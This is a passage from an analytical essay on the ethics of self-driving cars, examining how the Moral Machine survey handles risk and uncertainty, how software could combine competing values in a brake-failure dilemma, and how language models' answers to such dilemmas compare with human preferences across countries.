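Most surveys, including the Moral Machine, also tell people exactly what will happen. *The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment*, by Dennis Schuessler, criticises how the experiment treats probability. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* lists predetermined outcomes and perfect knowledge among the common objections to using trolley problems for cars.

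Making the outcomes certain can reverse a person's answer even if their values stay the same. Suppose someone wants to minimise deaths but counts the death of a pedestrian who crosses illegally as 0.7 of a death.

| | Everyone in the car's path dies | Brake-failure example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cost of staying | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 | 2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Weighted cost of swerving | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Preferred action | swerve | stay |

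A car that followed this person's answer to the Moral Machine version would swerve in the brake-failure example, which is the opposite of what they want.

Surveys in which the deaths are certain can also hide which rule a person follows. When everyone in the car's path will die, the worst-placed person has no chance of survival whether the car stays or swerves, so the two options tie under the maximin rule. Leben's later version of the rule breaks the tie by having the car swerve to save the larger number, as harm minimisation would. A person who follows that version and a person who wants to minimise harm would therefore give the same answer, even though they want opposite actions when the risks are 50% and 80%.

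Choosing to save a child over an elderly person in the Moral Machine shows that the child counts for more, but not how much more. If one path carries a 10% risk for the child and the other a 30% risk for the elderly person, a car that minimises weighted harm should protect the child only if the child's weight is more than three times the elderly person's. Yet someone who gives the child 1.1 times the weight would choose the same option in the survey as someone who gives the child ten times the weight.

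Participants may not believe that the outcomes are certain. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (2017) reports two experiments with cases similar to the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem. People thought the outcomes had different probabilities in the two cases, and these beliefs were related to their choices. Someone may refuse to push the man off the footbridge partly because they doubt that his body would stop the trolley. Similarly, a Moral Machine player might sacrifice passengers because they expect airbags to save some of them. Different choices could therefore reflect different beliefs about crashes rather than different values.

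Surveys can include uncertainty. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes a study in which Björn Meder, Nadine Fleischhut and Nina-Carolin Krumnau asked the public how a car should act under risk and uncertainty, and found a preference for default actions. A survey would still simplify what a car does, because a car makes a sequence of decisions in changing conditions rather than a single choice between two outcomes, as Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* points out.

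### Asking for considered beliefs

A better survey could vary the risks until a participant's answer changed. In the brake-failure example, researchers could keep each pedestrian's risk at 50%, start with a low risk for the passenger, and raise it until the participant no longer wanted the car to swerve. They could then repeat the questions with pedestrians who were crossing legally. Comparing the two turning points would help reveal the participant's reasons.

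| Turning point, illegal crossing | Turning point, legal crossing | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | wants the fewest deaths, but gives people who cross illegally a weight of 0.7 |
| 50% | 50% | follows the maximin rule |
| 70% | 70% | balances total deaths against the highest individual risk |

The first and third participants would give the same answers about illegal crossing but want different rules for pedestrians who obey the signal.

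Researchers should ask participants about both particular crashes and general rules, and show them where their answers conflict. A person who saved women in most of the dilemmas but wants cars to ignore gender could then decide which answer to change. If they kept the rule after seeing what it required in those crashes, that would be better evidence of a considered belief than either answer alone. Participants would also need to hear the main arguments on each side, have time to discuss them, and answer again some weeks later.

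Survey designers should ask every important question in several wordings and formats. Collective reflective equilibrium discards judgments that change with the wording. Support for ignoring gender was consistently high, at 97.9%, 92.6% and 89.5% in the three studies that described impartial treatment in different ways. Support for ignoring age was 77.3%, 61.1% and 41.2%, so a government could claim public support for either ignoring age or considering it by choosing the right question.

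Some people may have no settled view. Awad and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may have been inconsistent and not yet fully formed, and that the two methods in the *Nature* exchange may have drawn out different parts of them. A survey should therefore let people answer that they are unsure, and report how many changed their minds when they had more time or information. If most people kept changing their answers about age, counting their latest answers as votes would misrepresent what they want.

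## Whether software can represent moral disagreement

Even if a government consults people carefully, somebody has to turn their answers into a program that chooses one action for the car. Critics of pluralism in machine ethics conclude that software cannot represent several independent values, because a program that always chooses an action must have reduced its values to a single ranking with that action at the top. The brake-failure example tests this argument well because the main values at stake favour opposite actions.

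### Four ways to combine values

Suppose programmers care about both the expected number of deaths, which is lower if the car swerves, and the highest risk that any one person faces, which is lower if it stays on course. They could combine these values in several ways.

| Method | Settings in this example | What the car does | What the answer conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | equal weights | stays | the rate at which one value pays for the other |
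| Strict order of priorities | expected deaths first, highest risk second | swerves | the passenger's 80% risk, which plays no part |
| Fixed prohibitions, then free choice | no property before life, no weighing by personal features | either | how the final choice comes about |
| Weighted vote of moral theories | harm minimisation 40%, maximin 35%, responsibility for danger 25% | stays | how much each theory has at stake |

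With equal weights, adding the expected deaths to the highest risk gives 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 for staying and 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 for swerving, so the car stays. It swerves only if expected deaths have more than one and a half times the weight of the highest risk. The method therefore needs a relative weight for the two values, which Berlin thought nobody could fix in the abstract. The total also doesn't show how much each value contributed to it. One person with a 75% risk scores 1.5, the same as two people with a 50% risk each.

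A strict order of priorities needs no exchange rate between values. The program compares the actions on the most important value and uses the next value only to break a tie. If expected deaths come first, the car swerves, and would do so even if the passenger's risk were 99%. Because estimates almost never tie exactly, the second value rarely affects the decision. Programmers could give it more influence by treating any difference of less than 0.25 expected deaths as a tie. The car with failed brakes would then stay in its lane, but the same program could rank the options inconsistently when there are three paths.

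| Path | People at risk | Expected deaths | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | four, at 25% each | 1.0 | 25% |
| Straight on | two, at 40% each | 0.8 | 40% |
| Right | one, at 60% | 0.6 | 60% |

Left beats straight on, and straight on beats right, because expected deaths are tied in both comparisons and the option with the lower individual risk wins. But right beats left, because its expected deaths are lower by 0.4, which is too much to count as a tie. The car therefore goes right if the program first compares left with straight on and then compares the winner with right, but it goes left if the program starts with straight on and right.

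Fixed prohibitions, such as the German ban on weighing lives by personal features, allow both actions in the brake-failure example, so the car needs another way to choose, perhaps a coin toss or a default of staying in lane. The prohibitions also apply in the same way to hard and easy cases. If swerving carried only a 1% risk for the passenger, both actions would still be allowed, and a car that tossed a coin would drive at the pedestrians half the time. Programmers could add a rule against such obviously worse choices, but every added rule ranks more of the options.

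In a weighted vote, programmers give each moral theory a share of the votes that reflects how plausible they find it. With the shares in the table, staying wins by 60% to 40%. If programmers replaced the theory that people should bear the dangers they create with the theory that people who travel in heavy machines are to blame, swerving would win by 65% to 35%. A vote also doesn't account for how strongly a theory favours an action. If the passenger's risk from swerving fell to 51%, swerving would save almost half an expected death and raise the highest risk by one percentage point, but staying would still win by 60% to 40%. Counting the strength of each theory's preference would require a common scale for deaths and percentage points, which would again mean setting an exchange rate between them.

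Each of these programs ends in one action, as the critics say, but it does not need a single ranking to do so. The prohibitions leave some actions unranked, and the order with tolerances is circular. Nor does a ranking require a common measure. A strict order of priorities ranks every action, although no gain in the second value can make up for a loss in the first. The critics have a better practical argument that programs without a complete ranking can behave arbitrarily, as in the example of the three paths. That gives programmers a reason to want a ranking, but they still have to decide whose values go into it.

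### Action, process and reasons

Pluralism can enter through a car's individual actions, the process that sets its rules, or the reasons people receive afterwards. Everyday driving often allows a compromise in the action, but a car with failed brakes must either stay on course or swerve, so respect for the losing value has to come from the process or the reasons.

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose methods for both. They define a value conflict as a situation in which every option compromises some relevant value, and want developers to look for such conflicts before the car is on the road. In one example, cyclists feel intimidated by cars that pass close to them but obey the law. Developers would build a simple model of the encounter, in which the car gives the cyclists' comfort little importance, and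 search it for legal manoeuvres that cause distress. They would then show these scenes to cyclists, who might mention problems the developers had not thought of, such as splashing water or noise.

The developers could give the car better sensors for detecting signs of discomfort, disable close overtaking, or give less weight to travel time. In everyday traffic, a design change can therefore remove a conflict that developers would otherwise have to resolve by ranking the competing concerns.

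For conflicts that remain, Rakow and colleagues extend the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is considered safe to operate. They add a list of goals that the car may trade against one another, and the list may be only partly ordered. On a motorway, for example, a car might treat low emissions, short travel time and smooth traffic flow as incomparable and choose among them according to the situation. The driver might accept a journey up to 20% longer. If the car estimated with 85% confidence that the journey would exceed this limit, it would ask the driver what to do.

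With this design, engineers can write down incomparable goals, but the car still needs a way to choose among them. Rakow and colleagues suggest that it could learn preferences from its users' feedback, which would gradually make the partial order more complete. They leave open how often a car may disregard a value and still count as respecting it. One of their suggestions is a quota, such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A quota makes sense for emissions, which add up over many journeys. It is harder to justify for crashes, because a passenger who dies when the car puts pedestrians first does not benefit from its putting passengers first in other crashes.

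Asking a person also takes time. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car whose brakes fail 30 metres from a crossing reaches it in about two seconds. Rakow and colleagues therefore want the car to prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer arrives. In the brake-failure example, the car would use the fallback, so the decision would be one that somebody had made in advance.

Under the proposal, the car could still explain its decision afterwards by giving its goals, its beliefs about the situation and what it did. In the brake-failure example, it might report that it stayed in its lane because swerving would have given the passenger an 80% risk of death, even though swerving would have lowered the expected deaths by 0.2. The pedestrians' families would learn that the decision took their relatives' lives into account and why another consideration outweighed them. Such an explanation has value only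 if it gives the reasons that actually produced the action. This is fairly easy for a program with explicit goals but much harder for a language model, which learns from large amounts of text and has no written list of values.

### Early tests of language models

Researchers are studying language models as a way for cars to interpret traffic and plan manoeuvres. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) was the first test of such models on Moral Machine dilemmas. It presented four models with up to 50,000 text versions of the dilemmas. Most favoured saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as human players did. Google's PaLM 2 slightly favoured saving fewer people. The reason it gave when prompted was often that fewer people would die, even when the two groups were the same size or it had just chosen to save the smaller one.

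*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) was the largest of the early tests, covering 52 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 models were closest to human players overall but showed stronger preferences than people did, saving the larger group more than 95% of the time, compared with about 80% for people. Updates did not reliably bring models closer to human preferences, and one small model in Meta's Llama family ended up twice as far from them after an update. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto also noted that cars must decide within milliseconds, and that the larger, more human-like models are too slow to do this.

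Two other teams asked whether a model's answers vary with language as people's answers vary with culture. Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, used 6,500 dilemmas in the ten languages of the Moral Machine website. The answers changed with the language, but no model reproduced the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, compared the answers of 19 models in 107 languages with those of players from 130 countries. Only three models scored below 0.6 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 2.45 (the greatest possible distance). GPT-4o Mini, one of the worst, saved humans over animals every time. Models were no further from human preferences in languages with few speakers than in widely spoken ones.

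The two studies got very different results for Llama 3 70B. It was among the three models closest to human choices in the study by Jin and colleagues, but the furthest from them in the study by Vida and colleagues, where it tended to save the smaller group, and pets over humans. The instructions may explain the difference. Jin and colleagues had each model complete a sentence about whom the car should save, and presented the options in both orders. Vida and colleagues told the model that it was a self-driving car and had to type "1" or "2". Since Llama reversed several human preferences at once, it may have mixed up which group each number would kill. If so, its answers are weak evidence of its values. A small change in instructions could also reverse the decisions of a car that used such a model.

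### Where people disagree

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement directly, using 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each dilemma had about 32 human judgments, with written reasons. The researchers reworded the dilemmas so that models would not recognise them, then asked ten models to judge each one as many times as people had.

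When at least 90% of people agreed, the models' answers were close to theirs. In the most divided dilemmas, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points. If people were split evenly, a model might call the behaviour acceptable 84% of the time. Giving the models an imaginary age and gender did not help. Combining different models' answers reduced the gap slightly, to about 30 points.

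The models' reasons also drew on a narrower range of values. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in all the written reasons into 60 types. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the values in the models' reasons, compared with 35.2% in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% in the models' reasons and 5.5% in people's. Nine of the ten most common values were the same for both, but the models' reasons relied more heavily on the most common values and rarely included the rest.

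To widen the range, the researchers told the model to judge by sets of values drawn at random from those that people had mentioned in similar dilemmas. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 in dilemmas that divided people. The 5-point gap looks too small, because two random samples of 32 people from an evenly divided public would differ by about 10 points on average. The method also depends on thousands of reasons that people have written, which nobody has collected for traffic dilemmas. The dilemmas were about families and friends, not cars, and Reddit users do not represent the public.

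A broader test did include Moral Machine data. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 sources. In its simplest form, the score for a question with two answers is

score = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of a 50–50 guess)

where the error is the gap between the predicted and the actual share. If 75% of people would save the younger person, a 50–50 guess is wrong by 25 points. A model that predicts 100% is also wrong by 25 points, so it scores 0, although it has correctly identified the majority. The best model scored 40.8 out of 100, most scored below 20, and ten did worse than the 50–50 guess. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people agreed and made them worse where people disagreed. This training is part of what makes a model useful as an assistant, so the most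 helpful models may be poor guides to a divided public.

Larger models come closer to average human preferences. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model versions, the largest thousands of times the size of the smallest. The distance from the average Moral Machine answers was proportional to model size to the power of −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were closer than others of the same size. But most of the players whose answers make up this average came from Western countries, so a model could move closer to it without representing Japan or Mexico any better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, still describes models' preferences as almost deterministic and people's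 as graded, though it relies on Takemoto's early work for this.

### Differences between countries

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tested whether language models' decisions vary between countries as people's do. It adapted the Moral Machine's questions about whom to save into questions about whom a robot should help first, such as three care-home residents or one. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite each faced nine scenarios for each of four countries, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. With four styles of instruction and 100 repetitions, this made 57,600 decisions.

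The main measure compares countries in pairs. A pair scores +1 if the model's preference, such as favouring the young, is stronger in the country where Moral Machine players also showed it more strongly, −1 if it is weaker there, and 0 if it is the same in both. The average over 864 pairs was +0.086, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Mistral Large scored highest, at +0.315. GPT-4o often gave identical answers for all four countries, especially when the choice was between a larger and a smaller group. Each test put one scenario to a model 100 times in one language, and in just over half of the tests the model gave the same answer every time.

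Telling a model which country it was in made no difference on average. Also asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to −0.079. Adding descriptions of local tendencies raised it to +0.319, but these descriptions gave the model part of the answer and worsened its performance in choices between larger and smaller groups. Reasoning may therefore bring models closer to the global average, as Takemoto found in 2026, without helping them distinguish between countries.

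All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The audit used only one scenario for each combination of setting and question, and people might want a robot to share its attention differently from how they want a car to share danger. The audit is still the most direct evidence on whether models follow national differences, and it gives little reason to expect a car to adopt local values just because its passengers speak the local language.

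### What a national average leaves out

A model that matched every country's average exactly could still miss moral disagreement within a country. Imagine two countries in which people save the younger person in 70% of choices. In the first, everyone saves the younger person about seven times in ten. In the second, 70% of people always save the young and 30% always save the old. The average effect is 0.4 in both, so the model would treat the countries identically, even though only the second contains two opposed moral camps.

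Random variation in the model's answers would not represent the 30% who would save the older person either. If the car saved the older person in three crashes out of ten, it would match the national figures, but neither camp would accept that as its rule. If it always saved the younger person, the minority would think it chose wrongly every time.

Developers could keep the camps apart by training a separate model for each. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one version of GPT-4o to pursue its own interests and another to follow a rule that everyone could adopt. Both versions' answers favoured cars that save more lives. The self-interested version's stated willingness to buy such a car fell when family members would be riding in it, as it did among the Americans surveyed by Bonnefon and colleagues. The other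 version's willingness did not fall. Developers can therefore build models that disagree in recognisable ways, but a car that used several of them would have to combine their answers, which raises the same difficulties as a weighted vote.

There is still a good case for using national averages. Cars that share a road need a common rule, and on a question with two answers, following the majority overrides the fewest people. The realistic alternative may also be worse, because without a public benchmark, the choice would depend on which company supplied the software, and nobody might notice. In the audit's American scenarios about social status, DeepSeek R1 chose to help the higher-status person first about 3% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so about 90% of the time.

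The audit uses the national scores only to describe what people prefer and to detect models that don't reflect those preferences, and laws against discrimination can still override the scores. A regulator could also require manufacturers to publish how people were divided along with the average. People in the second imaginary country would then know that their cars follow a rule that 30% of the population rejects.
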